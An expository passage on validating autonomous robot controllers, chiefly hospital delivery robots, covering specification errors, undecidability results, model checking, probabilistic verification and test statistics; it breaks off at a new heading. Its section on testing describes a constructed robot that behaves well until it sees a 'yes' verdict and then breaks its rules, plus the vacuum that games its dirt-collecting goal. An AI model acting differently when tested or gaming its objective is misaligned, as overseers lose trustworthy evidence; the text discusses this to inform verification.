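# Validating autonomous robot controllers before deployment without exhaustive testing or formal verification

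## What has to be checked before a robot is deployed

An autonomous robot's controller is the program that turns sensor readings into actions without a person steering the robot from moment to moment. Before the robot is deployed, someone has to judge whether the controller will behave acceptably in situations that nobody has tried. Engineers call this validation, which means checking that a system does what people need and accept. Nobody can test a robot in every situation it might meet, and a mathematical proof covers only what its authors could model and state precisely.

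This judgement matters more when a person supervises the robot less. A remote operator can step in when a decision turns out to be hard, but a fully autonomous robot has no operator. For this reason, Fisher, Cardoso and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Verification and Validation Challenges for Inspection Robots*, call for much stronger checking as autonomy grows.

### A delivery robot in a hospital

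A hospital robot that carries medicines and laboratory samples between the pharmacy, wards and laboratory shares the corridors with patients, visitors, nurses and beds on wheels. The CBS News article *Robots, already in hospitals, are ready to roll in other industries* describes one such robot, Moxi, at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles. It collects lab samples from a patient's room, drops off toiletries, calls a lift and goes to the supply room. In Japan, Toyota has run 24 of its Potaro robots at Toyota Memorial Hospital since May 2023. Toyota's *Coexistence With the In-Hospital Transport Robot Potaro* gives a transport success rate of 99 percent and a total distance of 27,000 km as of January 2026. These are the company's own figures, and the success rate doesn't measure how the robots affected other people's journeys, which turned out to matter a good deal.

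The controller of such a robot takes in distances from a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), camera images, an estimate of the robot's position on a map, the delivery order, and signals from lifts and automatic doors. It sends motor commands, typically many times a second, and makes slower choices such as which corridor to take or whether to wait. A fleet also needs a layer that assigns jobs. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (Siwek and Świetlicka, 2026) describes one that takes a transport request and the state of the hospital (free staff, time left before the deadline, pressure on the lifts) and chooses whether to send a human or a robot. All these layers are part of the controller, since a fault in any of them changes what the robot does.

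Engineers can write a controller by hand or have a computer learn it from data. The navigation of the hospital robot Potaro is largely hand-written. According to Toyota's *Bring Potaro to Medical Sites as Soon as Possible!*, the robot follows a stored map, a list of waypoints and many rules about which corridors to use, where to stop and how to handle lifts and doors. Before entering a corridor too narrow for two robots, it must stop and get the right of way. Setting this up for the first hospital took about four months.

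For a learned controller, engineers choose the structure, the training data and the measure of success. A training procedure then sets the controller's internal numbers, which are often the connection strengths of a neural network. Fisher and colleagues describe an underwater robot whose network steers it by setting rudder angle and thrust. Hospital robots are also starting to use learned components. Diligent Robotics (2026), the maker of Moxi, announced a second version with a "world model", a learned model of the robot's surroundings. The company trains it on its whole fleet's experience and intends to keep improving it through software updates. The source is a press release, so its claims about confident and safe movement are the maker's own.

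An engineer can read a hand-written rule and trace it back to the requirement that prompted it, though somebody must first have thought of the situation the rule covers. A learned controller usually has no such rule to read. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes machine-learning solutions as black boxes that solve a problem most of the time, but leave it unclear whether a solution is reliable or why the system learned it. Many robots combine learned perception with higher-level hand-written rules, and evidence for one part does not automatically cover the other.

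### Verification and validation

Charisi and colleagues divide the work into specifying what a system should do in a given circumstance, verifying that it does this, and validating that the requirements are what users want. The specification states precisely what the controller must and must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies the specification. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, express verification as the question "Did I build the system right?" and validation, which they call "validity", as "Did I build the right system?"

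A verification theorem has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A robot with a correct proof can therefore still behave unacceptably if the assumptions are false where it works or if the requirements are wrong.

Potaro's software slowed and stopped the robot when something was in the way, and recalculated the route if the stop went on too long. Toyota explains that this logic assumed staff would step aside, which they did in staff areas because they knew how the robot moved. When Toyota tried the robots in areas with many patients, who did not have this experience, robots and people often could not get past each other smoothly. A proof that the software behaved well among people who step aside would still have been valid, but it would not have shown that this assumption failed around patients.

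Russell and colleagues illustrate wrong requirements with a robot vacuum cleaner, an example from Russell and Norvig's textbook. If the requirement is to clean up as much dirt as possible, and the machine can empty its dirt container, the behaviour that scores best is to dump the dirt on the floor, clean it up, and dump it again. One could correctly prove that a controller that does this meets its specification, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

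The designers could find the fault only by comparing the specification with what people want from a vacuum cleaner, and nobody has written that down in a form from which proofs can start. Russell and colleagues conclude that the specification itself cannot be verified. Even if someone wrote a formal definition of "desirable" and proved that the specification implied it, there would be the same doubt about the definition. The better requirement that the designers could have written is also open to this doubt, because a machine could meet it by running all night to keep the floor spotless, which would wake the household.

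A hospital delivery robot needs more than the requirement "do not hit anyone, and stop if the way is not clear", because stopping is sometimes the wrong response. Toyota's *Robots Carrying Medicine in Place of Humans!* reports that in corridors about 2.1 metres wide, where a robot and a bed need about 2.3 metres to pass comfortably, the robot stopped and the bed could not get through. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a harder case, in which stretchers fill the corridor and move at 3.0 metres per second towards a robot whose top speed is 2.85. The robot cannot outrun them for long, and if it stops, it stays in their path. It has to leave the corridor, for instance by entering a side room, and a rule that only mentions stopping does not make it do so.

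Toyota addressed this with a system of 242 ceiling cameras that lets a robot wait outside a narrow corridor when a large object is coming. Toyota says the robots now give way as intended several times a day. It also says that people sometimes prefer the robot to go first, and that distinguishing the two situations remains future work. The specification was therefore still incomplete after the robots had entered service.

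A controller can follow all its rules while the service it is meant to improve gets slightly worse, and this is much harder to see than a blocked bed. Siwek and Świetlicka simulated a dispatch controller using 33,079 transport requests from a hospital in Freiburg. The controller gave a robot a job only when a set of explicit conditions was met. Adding two robots raised the share of late or incomplete requests by 0.37 percentage points, and lateness among urgent requests by 0.82 points. Part of the reason is that people still had to load, receive, clean and rescue the robots, which took 56.4 minutes of staff time per 100 beds per day. Siwek and Świetlicka had to assume the staffing, the deadlines and the mix of goods, so the size of the effect is uncertain and another hospital might well see a gain.

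### Why nobody can test everything

One might hope to get round a faulty specification by trying every situation and letting people look at the results. Counting rules this out. Describe the robot's surroundings very crudely, by 20 conditions that are each either true or false: a person ahead, a bed approaching, the lift door open, the floor wet, and so on. At any one step there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations. Over 10 steps, if every combination can follow every other, the number of different sequences is

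(2^20)^10 = 2^200 ≈ 1.6 × 10^60.

A test run is one execution of the controller under chosen conditions, in simulation or on a real robot. If twenty yes/no conditions can each take either value at every step, there are 2^200 possible test runs of ten steps, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A simulator that completed a billion test runs a second would need about 5 × 10^43 years to complete them all. Ten steps cover only one second for a controller that updates its commands ten times a second. A twenty-first condition would multiply the total by 1,024, and real distances and speeds can take far more than two values.

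Most of these sequences are impossible or uninteresting. For example, a wet floor does not dry and become wet again within a fifth of a second. But even if only one sequence in 10^30 deserved a test run, the same simulator would still need some 5 × 10^13 years, thousands of times the age of the universe. In practice, testers group similar situations and try a few from each group. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the controller treats all members of a group alike. An engineer can often confirm this for a short hand-written rule by reading the program, but usually not for a large neural network. A proof can cover unlimited numbers of cases at once, but undecidability theorems limit what any general method can prove about programs, and any error in the specification carries over to the proof.

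Developers can also reduce the evidence they need by limiting a robot's operating conditions, which are the places, people, tasks and weather it is meant for. A robot for staff corridors needs less evidence than one for a busy ward. But developers don't notice some of these conditions until they change. In March 2025 Toyota took Potaro to a second hospital, Chitahanto Medical Center. According to Toyota, the preparations on a computer took only a few days, but on site the robots did not work smoothly with other companies' doors and lifts, and engineers were making fixes until just before the demonstration.

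People are part of the operating conditions too. *Robots in organizations* (Mutlu and Forlizzi, 2008) reports ethnographic fieldwork in a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. According to Boinot's summary in *A robot as a co-worker?*, relations with the robot were better in the post-natal unit, where critical situations were rarer and staff had less to juggle, and the team regarded it as a useful colleague. One ward's acceptance of a robot is therefore fairly weak evidence that other wards in the same hospital will accept it.

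### Possible futures and their desirability

A specification divides behaviour into permitted and forbidden, but much of what people dislike about a robot is permitted. Describing that behaviour requires the idea of a possible future, which is one complete course of events that the controller and its surroundings could produce, up to a stated time limit. For example, in a delivery with a limit of 20 minutes, the robot might reach the ward in nine minutes without anyone having to step aside. It might instead arrive in twelve minutes after holding up a bed for two, or it might knock a patient over. The same controller can produce all three futures, depending on who is in the corridor.

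The desirability utility of a possible future measures how much the people concerned want it. For illustration, they might give these three futures 0.9, 0.3 and 0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Blocking the bed now counts against the controller even if no rule forbids it. A controller's expected desirability is the average desirability of its possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. People have to supply the numbers, and they can get them wrong just as they can get a rule wrong. A patient, a pharmacist and a nurse pushing the bed may also disagree about them.

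Such faults do less harm and are easier to fix if they are found at design time, the period before deployment when developers can still easily change or reject a controller. At runtime, when the robot is at work, a fault affects the people around it. Toyota found one fault by putting an early robot in front of its users. Toyota Times' *A Look Inside the Giant Hospital Staffed Entirely by Toyota Employees* (2025) reports that the cart was built into that robot, so nurses had to transfer the goods by hand, which defeated much of the purpose. According to Toyota Times, the company and the hospital also needed nearly two years to agree on what the robots should do. Controllers that keep learning blur the boundary between design time and runtime. If a maker retrains its model on fleet data and sends out an update, the hospital has in effect received a new controller, and evidence about the old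 one applies only as far as someone can show that the change did no harm.

### The kinds of evidence

Five kinds of evidence can inform the decision to deploy a robot. Formal verification checks whether a model of the controller satisfies the specification in every case the model covers. Test runs show what the controller did under the conditions that testers picked. A score of expected desirability rates how good a design's likely futures are overall for the people who will live with them. Human judgement is needed to decide whether those people would accept such futures and whether the specification has left out something they care about. Monitoring during operation checks whether the robot is still behaving as expected, in the conditions for which its developers approved it.

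## What can and cannot be proved from a controller's program

A proof can cover an unlimited number of cases, but there are limits to what an algorithm can determine about programs. Rice's theorem of 1953 shows that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property. For ordinary software, this rules out the kind of tool a hospital might want, which would read any robot's controller and report whether the robot will always behave acceptably.

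Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, proved a counterpart of Rice's theorem for robots. The original theorem does not directly cover robots because it is about programs that take one input and then either stop with an answer or run for ever, whereas a robot's controller keeps receiving inputs and has to respond to each one in limited time.

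### A robot as an endless stream of responses

In this model a controller repeats one short cycle. It reads a situation s, which consists of the signals on all its input ports, and sends out a behaviour b, which consists of the signals on its output ports. The robot's history is then an endless run:

(s₀, b₀)(s₁, b₁)(s₂, b₂) …

There are finitely many possible signals, and each cycle has a fixed maximum number of instructions, so the robot always responds in time. Let L_R be the set of all runs that robot R could produce, over all the sequences of situations it could meet, and let L_P be the set of all runs that have property P. The robot satisfies P if L_R ⊆ L_P, which means every run it could produce has the property. An example of a property for the hospital robot is "never drive forward while the lidar shows a person less than half a metre ahead".

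Wiedermann and van Leeuwen call this the validation problem, but they assume the property is already specified precisely, so in Charisi and colleagues' terms it is a verification problem.

A property is non-trivial if at least one robot satisfies it and at least one does not. It is regular if it meets two conditions:

- A run that violates P still violates it if the robot first spends some finite time idle.
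- If a run in which the robot does nothing violates P, it still violates P after any finite period of activity.

The driving rule is regular, because waiting at the start does not undo a later violation and a robot that never moves never breaks the rule. "The robot eventually delivers every order" is also regular. A rule that covers only the first 20 minutes is not regular, because a robot could idle for 20 minutes and then do what the rule forbids. The theorem therefore does not apply to a score over futures with a time limit.

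### Why no checker works for every robot

Theorem 1 of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen states that if P is regular and non-trivial, no algorithm can decide for every robot, from its program, whether it satisfies P. The proof uses the halting problem, which concerns Turing machines, simple mathematical models of computers with unlimited memory. These machines can be numbered, and no algorithm can decide for every number e whether machine e eventually stops when given e as input.

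Suppose there were a checker that decided P for every robot. One could then proceed as follows.

1. Choose any number e. Take an idle robot, which sends out "nothing" in every cycle but can compute internally, and let it simulate machine e on input e. It simulates only a few steps per cycle, so each cycle stays short.
2. Since P is non-trivial, there is a good robot that satisfies P and a bad robot that does not. All idle robots behave alike, so either all of them satisfy P or none does.
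3. If idle robots satisfy P, build a robot M(e) that stays idle while the simulation runs and turns into the bad robot if machine e stops. By the first condition of regularity, the idle start does not excuse what follows.
4. If idle robots violate P, build M(e) so that it acts as the good robot while the simulation runs and goes idle for ever if machine e stops. By the second condition, the good start does not excuse the idling.
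5. In both cases M(e) violates P exactly when machine e stops. Give the program of M(e) to the checker, and its answer settles whether machine e stops. No algorithm can do this for every e, so the checker cannot exist.

For the driving rule, M(e) stands still in the corridor while it runs an unrelated calculation, and starts driving at people if the calculation ever ends. For the delivery requirement, M(e) makes its deliveries while the calculation runs, and stops moving permanently if it ends.

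The proof assumes robots that can run any computation, either on board or in the cloud. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen add that the set of robots satisfying P is not even recursively enumerable. This means no procedure can eventually confirm every robot that satisfies P without also confirming some that don't, even if it may run forever on those that don't. M(e) illustrates why, since an observer will notice if the calculation ends but can never establish by watching that it won't.

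Earlier papers reached similar conclusions with different arguments. *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) uses Rice's theorem to conclude that no general automated procedure can verify that an agent always follows a set of rules. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) constructs a dilemma in which a robot can act correctly only if it solves the halting problem for another agent's program.

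### Testing a robot that can see the verdict

A tester who can also run the robot has more information than the program alone provides. In Theorem 2 of Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, a verifier reads the complete program, feeds the robot situations it chooses for a finite time, then stops and answers yes or no. The theorem states that when P is regular and non-trivial, no deterministic verifier, even one that isn't an algorithm, gives the right answer for every robot.

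The proof assumes that the robot can see the verifier's progress, including the verdict. It also assumes that the verdict does not depend on which test the verifier chose, so a verifier that returns "no" after one test would have returned "no" after any other.

One can then build a robot that satisfies P until it receives the verdict, and starts to violate P only if the verdict is "yes". A "yes" is therefore wrong. A "no" is also wrong, because the verifier would have returned "no" after every possible test, so the robot never receives a "yes" and never violates P. This robot does not need unlimited memory.

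Both assumptions are strong. Testers don't have to tell a robot that its test is over or how it went. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen concede that the consistency requirement is quite strong, but defend it as necessary for a reliable verifier. Real testers routinely violate it, for instance when they find a fault on one route through the hospital and none on another. The theorem still gives a good reason to hide the signs of a test from the controller and to check the program for code that reacts to them.

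An earlier report, *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour* (van Leeuwen and Wiedermann, 2021), applies a similar argument to a checking module that the robot can consult. The robot queries the module about whether its next action will satisfy P, then does the opposite of what the module predicts. This version holds for robots with limited memory, as long as the module is small enough to run on the robot or the robot can access it externally. The robot cannot do this if its maker checks the program on separate computers that have far more memory than the robot and no connection to it.

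### How far the results reach

These theorems concern a single procedure that must work for all programs, so they don't show that it is impossible to prove how a particular robot will behave. A hospital buying a controller needs an answer about only that controller. If machine e consists of a single instruction that repeats forever, for example, an engineer can immediately see that M(e) never leaves its idle state and can prove that it obeys the driving rule.

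A guarantee about one program can be total, relative to its model and specification, but a tool that accepts arbitrary programs cannot always give one. People often overlook this difference. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026), a proposal for university teaching, concludes from Rice's theorem that guarantees about automated code review or "aligned" AI can never be total, which is correct only for such a tool. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a related point. Alfonseca and colleagues had used computability theory to argue that nobody can guarantee the safety of a superintelligent system, and the Centre replied that their argument does not preclude practical safety work.

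The theorems are also limited by the fact that real robots have finite memory. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable when finite-state automata can describe both the robot's runs and the property. But a controller with one megabyte of memory has up to 2^8,000,000 states, a number with more than 2.4 million digits, and no computer will ever list them all. Engineers therefore have to describe the robot with a much smaller model and justify that model.

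In the single-author preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) claims that no algorithm can certify a highly expressive system "infallibly, completely, and tractably". The claimed limit holds even for finite machines, if the check has to cover the class of all finite hardware configurations. It does not apply to a check that gives up one of the three properties, and for a delivery robot the obvious one to give up is completeness.

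An incomplete checker may return "don't know". It never approves a bad controller, but it fails to approve some good ones. Neither Utrecht theorem rules out such a checker, since both concern checkers that always decide. When the checker returns "don't know", the developer has to rewrite a controller that may have been fine. This is usually acceptable in engineering, because the developer can choose how to write the program.

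In the Utrecht papers, van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that developers may use, and their 2022 paper ends by calling for "correctness-by-construction", building a system in steps that each preserve a proof. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) also prove that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AI models, but hold that developers can build provably aligned systems from operations already proved aligned. No sensible developer would write M(e), and a programming language for controllers that forbids open-ended background calculations would prevent it.

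Rice's theorem covers only traits that depend on a machine's inputs and outputs, as Fox (2024) points out in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. It does not apply to running time, or to what a machine writes to memory and then erases, because two machines with the same outputs can differ in these. For example, a hospital might require that the robot never store a patient's face, and two robots that behave identically in the corridor could differ on this. Fox, who was answering Alfonseca and colleagues, shows only that the usual argument does not settle whether such traits are decidable. Few requirements for a delivery robot are of this kind, since most of what people care about is its behaviour.

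### Do the theorems rule out ethical governors?

An ethical governor is a module that checks a robot's intended actions while the robot runs and blocks the unacceptable ones. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen go too far when they write that their results rule out the existence of such governors.

A filter between the controller and the motors can replace every forward command with "stop" while the lidar shows a person less than half a metre ahead. The filtered robot then satisfies the driving rule whatever its controller does, even if the controller is M(e). The theorem on programs shows only that it is impossible to determine whether the controller would break the rule without the filter, and the filter doesn't need to determine this. The corollary about governors in the 2021 report concerns a different kind of module, one that correctly judges the interactions of all robots in all situations.

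Filters have several limits, none of which comes from the halting problem. They work only if the robot can recognise a violation before it happens and always has an acceptable alternative. A robot facing the fast stretchers that Kim and colleagues simulated, for example, cannot rely on stopping. Blocking commands can't make a robot deliver every order. A filter also can't check whether a robot acts ethically until someone has defined what that means.

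Researchers have verified governors against stated rules. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes one such governor, for a robot that can step in when a person walks towards danger. A planner proposes two or three tasks, and the governor ranks them by Asimov's three laws of robotics, which the researchers used as a test set of rules despite their known faults. For each pair of tasks, a law can favour one, favour the other or be neutral. Three tasks form three pairs, so three laws give up to 3^9 = 19,683 combinations. A program searched the possible rankings and confirmed that the governor chose a task violating the third law only when all the alternatives violated the first or second. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) applies verification to a related module, a "consequence engine" that predicts the outcomes of actions during operation.

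As Dennis and Fisher say, this verified that the program followed the chosen preferences, and did not validate the preferences.

### Model checking on a delivery robot

The search in that study is an example of model checking. A model checker determines whether a property holds in every state of a formal specification, often a finite-state machine (Luckcuck, 2021, *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*). Engineers usually write the property in temporal logic, which can express "always" and "eventually".

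Suppose a delivery robot has to cross a narrow corridor that beds also use. At each time step, the robot is waiting outside, in the first half, in the second half, or out at the far end, and a bed is away, near the corridor, or in it. The controller lets the robot enter only if a camera shows that the bed is away, and the robot then needs one time step for each half. A bed that is away may stay away or come near. A bed that is near enters the corridor on the next step and may stay there for any number of steps before it goes away. The requirement is that the robot and the bed are never in the corridor together.

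The model checker starts with the robot waiting and the bed in any position. It works out every state that can follow, then every state that can follow those, and continues until nothing new appears. Here it soon finds a violation:

(waiting, away) → (first half, near) → (second half, in corridor)

The bed comes near just as the robot enters. This sequence is called a counterexample, and it tells the engineer what to repair. Suppose the engineer moves the camera further out, so that every bed spends one step in a new position, "far", before it is near. The controller still enters only when the bed is away. There are now 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and the search gives this result:

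| Robot | Bed away | Bed far | Bed near | Bed in corridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | reachable | reachable | reachable | reachable |
| First half | reachable | reachable | unreachable | unreachable (forbidden) |
| Second half | reachable | reachable | reachable | unreachable (forbidden) |
| Out | reachable | reachable | reachable | reachable |

The robot can reach 13 states, and neither forbidden state is among them. This is a proof for infinitely many sequences of any length.

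A requirement that the robot always gets through eventually would still fail, because a bed could stay in the corridor forever. The engineer can either give the robot another route or assume that every bed eventually leaves. Under that assumption the requirement holds, since the robot enters as soon as the corridor is free. The model checker reveals this choice but cannot establish whether beds in the hospital always leave.

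The number of combinations grows quickly in real models. With ten beds instead of one, the example has 4^11 combinations, about 4.2 million, and with thirty it has about 4.6 × 10^18. Engineers call this state space explosion, and they respond by modelling only what matters to one requirement. Luckcuck describes a check of robots built on the Robot Operating System, a widely used software framework. The check modelled only how fast components send messages and how many messages the receivers can store, and it showed that the stores never overflow. In a larger case, Webster and colleagues formalised the UK's Rules of the Air and checked the decision-making program of a pilotless aircraft against them.

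Theorem proving can handle infinitely many states, including continuous positions and speeds. It derives the requirement from axioms by logical steps, some of which a person has to supply. Mitsch and colleagues used it to prove that a ground rover keeps its distance from fixed and moving obstacles, and the software found 85 percent of the proof steps automatically. Luckcuck warns that the method takes longer to learn than model checking, and that its results are harder to explain to people without a mathematical background.

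### Proofs about probabilities

Often the realistic requirement is that something should be rare. Probabilistic model checking handles such requirements by assigning numbers to the transitions between states. In a continuous-time Markov chain, each transition from the current state has a rate, and the chance of leaving the state within time t is 1 − e^(−t·r), where r is the sum of the rates. The chance that a particular transition occurs first is its rate divided by r.

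Suppose that a robot waiting at a lift gets in at a rate of 0.5 per minute, gives up and calls for help at 0.09 per minute, and blocks a bed at 0.01 per minute. The chance that it blocks a bed before anything else happens is 0.01/0.60, or 1.7 percent. Over 20 such waits, the chance of at least one blocked bed is about 29 percent. If the true blocking rate is 0.02 per minute, that chance rises to about 49 percent. The calculation is exact, but its accuracy depends on the rates, which nobody knows well before deployment.

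Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots*, replace each uncertain rate with an interval. They treat regular and very rare events differently. For a regular event, the usual Bayesian estimate after n events in time t is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t),

where λ₀ is the rate that experts expected beforehand and t₀ says how many hours of observation their opinion is worth. Experts disagree, so the method accepts ranges for both. If they expected between 0.01 and 0.04 blocked beds an hour, gave this opinion a weight of 50 to 150 hours, and then saw 6 blocked beds in 200 hours, the estimate lies between 0.021 and 0.034.

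Catastrophic failures need a different treatment because there are usually none to count. A robot that causes one serious accident per 1,000 hours on average has a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 hours without one. Zhao and colleagues therefore ask experts only for partial beliefs, such as a 90 percent chance that the failure rate is below some bound. Infinitely many probability distributions fit these beliefs, so the method calculates the lowest and highest estimates of the rate that any of them would give after the observed accident-free time. A model checker then turns the intervals for the rates into intervals for quantities such as the chance of failure and the energy use.

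Their case study is a simulated underwater robot that inspects six anchor chains of floating wind turbines and cleans them where necessary. The robot should clean as many chains as possible, but its chance of mission failure must not exceed 5 percent and its expected energy use must not exceed the energy it has left. The researchers assigned a probability of about 0.88 to the damage rate being below a bound of 1 to 2 × 10⁻⁸, and about 0.10 to it being between that bound and ten times that bound.

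At the third chain, the robot compared eight plans, all of which met the limits. It chose the one that would clean the most chains, but the cleaning failed. After accounting for this failure and the lost energy, it found seven acceptable plans and tried again, but that attempt also failed. Five plans remained for the third attempt, which worked. By the time it was cleaning the last chain, the robot had cleaned three others, skipped one, and found one that needed no cleaning.

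The study shows that the method can run during a mission and responds sensibly to unfavorable evidence. It does not establish that the real chance of failure would stay below 5 percent, because it simulated only one mission and its bound on rare damage came largely from the assumed beliefs. Calculation time also roughly doubled with each additional chain left to plan for. A developer could use the same intervals at design time to see at least how much of a reassuring figure depends on opinion.

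### Test suites that amount to a proof

Even if engineers verify a model, the program that runs on the robot may differ from it. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (Gleirscher and Peleska, 2021) addresses this problem for a safety supervisor, a small controller that watches for hazards and orders a response. The paper's example is a factory cell where a person and a robot arm share welding and assembly work. The supervisor handles three hazards, including a person being close to the active welder. Each hazard is inactive, active or mitigated, so there are at most 3³ = 27 risk states.

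Software first models everything the person, the robot and the equipment might do, then selects a supervisor that keeps the risk acceptable in that model. This process, called synthesis, is one form of correctness by construction. The software derives both the robot's C++ program and a finite-state machine from the selected supervisor. The state machine serves as the reference for testing, and a known algorithm, the H-Method, generates a test suite from it.

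The suite is complete, meaning that every program that differs from the reference in its responses fails at least one test, and every equivalent program passes them all. A finite number of tests can achieve this only under assumptions about the program:

- The program has the same number of control states as the reference. Otherwise it could contain a hidden counter and change its behaviour after a sequence longer than any test.
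- The program contains the same conditions for reacting to its inputs. This justifies testing one value from each group of inputs, because the program treats the whole group alike.

Gleirscher and Peleska check both assumptions by analysing the source code. A robot that behaves well only until its test ends would fail this analysis, because it needs extra states to keep track of the test. The method does not apply to large neural networks because they have no comparable list of states and conditions to inspect.

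The test equipment can also contain errors. To look for them, the researchers automatically generate faulty versions of the program and check that the test suite catches every one that behaves differently from the original. The paper describes work in progress. Passing every test proves something only about the supervisor's code, and only on the assumption that someone has validated the model of the person and the robot.

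### Proofs about learned controllers

Proofs about neural networks exist, mostly for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains a network to hold an iron ball in the air with a magnet. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the system. If the number falls along every path until the ball is at the desired height, the ball must end up there. A solver confirmed the required conditions for every state in a stated region. But the system has only three state variables, and the demonstration was numerical.

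*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) explains that exact methods, which search until they find a counterexample or rule one out, scale poorly to deeper networks and larger state spaces. The alternative is bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If a distance lies between 0.3 and 0.5 metres and a neuron computes half the distance plus 0.1, its output lies between 0.25 and 0.35.

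Ranges don't record how one neuron's value depends on another's. If two neurons both pass on the distance and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the ranges alone allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors add up over many layers, until the checker returns "don't know" for a controller that is safe. The 2026 paper reduces the problem by tracking these dependencies and by training the controller together with the mathematical object that proves its stability, so the network is trained for provability as well as performance. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) takes a related approach, using verification to guide the repair of a learned controller.

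Neither the magnet example nor these methods come close to covering a hospital robot that steers by camera. For such robots, Luckcuck recommends that the main decisions come from rules engineers can verify, that no learned component drive the motors directly, and that a simple governor keep the learned component's output within safe limits. This seems the most realistic route to a proof today, though it proves something about the limits and very little about how the network behaves within them.

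### What a proof leaves open

Every proof is about a model. In the corridor example, a bed spends one step far away and one step near before it enters. Someone running with a stretcher might cover both distances in a single step. Adding this one possibility to the model brings the collision back:

(waiting, away) → (first half, far) → (second half, in corridor)

A correct proof about a controller may not hold once the robot is deployed, even if the controller is unchanged, because the real world can differ from the design-time model. Luckcuck considers this difference perhaps the biggest external obstacle to verifying autonomous systems, and recommends checking the model's assumptions while the robot runs.

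The proof also relied on the camera. In the model, "the bed is away" was a fact, but on the robot it is the output of a perception system, which may miss a bed in poor light or mistake it for a trolley. Luckcuck notes that proofs about a robot's decisions assume that its sensors work correctly. Proving the perception system correct would require a definition of a bed in terms of pixels, which nobody has. Researchers can check narrower properties of a neural network, such as whether two images that look the same to a person can receive different labels. A network could pass this check and still fail to recognise a type of bed that was missing from its training data.

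The specification can also be wrong. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home program that was supposed to evacuate people in a fire, by day or by night. It followed the principle of double effect, under which one may not use a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it uses electricity. At night people needed the lights on to see their way out, so the lights were a means to their safety. The program therefore ruled out the evacuation, although the total value was positive.

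Each rule and number looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher argue that many people would have approved them without noticing the consequence. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to repair it when they first described it. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate, later effect of the lights, so that it is no longer a means to anything.

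## What simulated and real test runs show

A test run executes the whole controller, including neural networks too large to verify by proof, and nobody has to define a bed in terms of pixels first. But a run only shows what happened once, under one set of conditions. To draw a conclusion about other deliveries, a tester has to treat the runs as a sample, and the size of the sample limits what the tester can conclude.

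### How many clean runs a claim needs

Suppose a hospital robot makes n test deliveries without a failure. If each delivery fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the luckier the robot must have been. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make the result less than 5 percent likely, so the highest failure rate they can't rule out is the solution of

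(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n.

If a robot completes n deliveries without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 such deliveries, the bound is 1 percent. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million deliveries without a failure. At ten minutes each, these would take one robot 57 years of continuous work, and a fleet of 24, the size of Toyota's, about 2.4 years. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need 4.7 million runs in total.

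Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, report that most studies try a controller on real hardware only about 20 to 40 times. Even if a controller succeeds in 30 out of 30 trials, its true failure rate could be almost 10 percent.

The 95 percent means that a controller worse than the bound would have at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this particular controller is good enough, which also depends on how good such controllers tend to be. Testing more versions makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck. Suppose every version of a controller fails in 1 percent of deliveries, and a version must complete 300 clean runs to pass. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of twenty versions passes is about 63 percent.

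The rule also assumes that the runs are independent. If 3,000 simulated runs consist of 100 situations repeated 30 times each, and the situation alone determines the outcome, only 100 of the runs are independent, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the test runs resemble deployment. The test deliveries have to be a random draw from the deliveries the robot will actually make, with the same mix of corridors, people and times of day. Suppose the robot meets a bed in a narrow corridor in 5 percent of real deliveries and always blocks it, but the test site has no narrow corridors. The robot could complete 3 million runs there without a failure and still fail in 5 percent of its deliveries at the hospital. Potaro had a milder form of this problem when it moved from working around staff, who stepped aside, to working around patients, who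 often didn't.

### Choosing runs that reveal more

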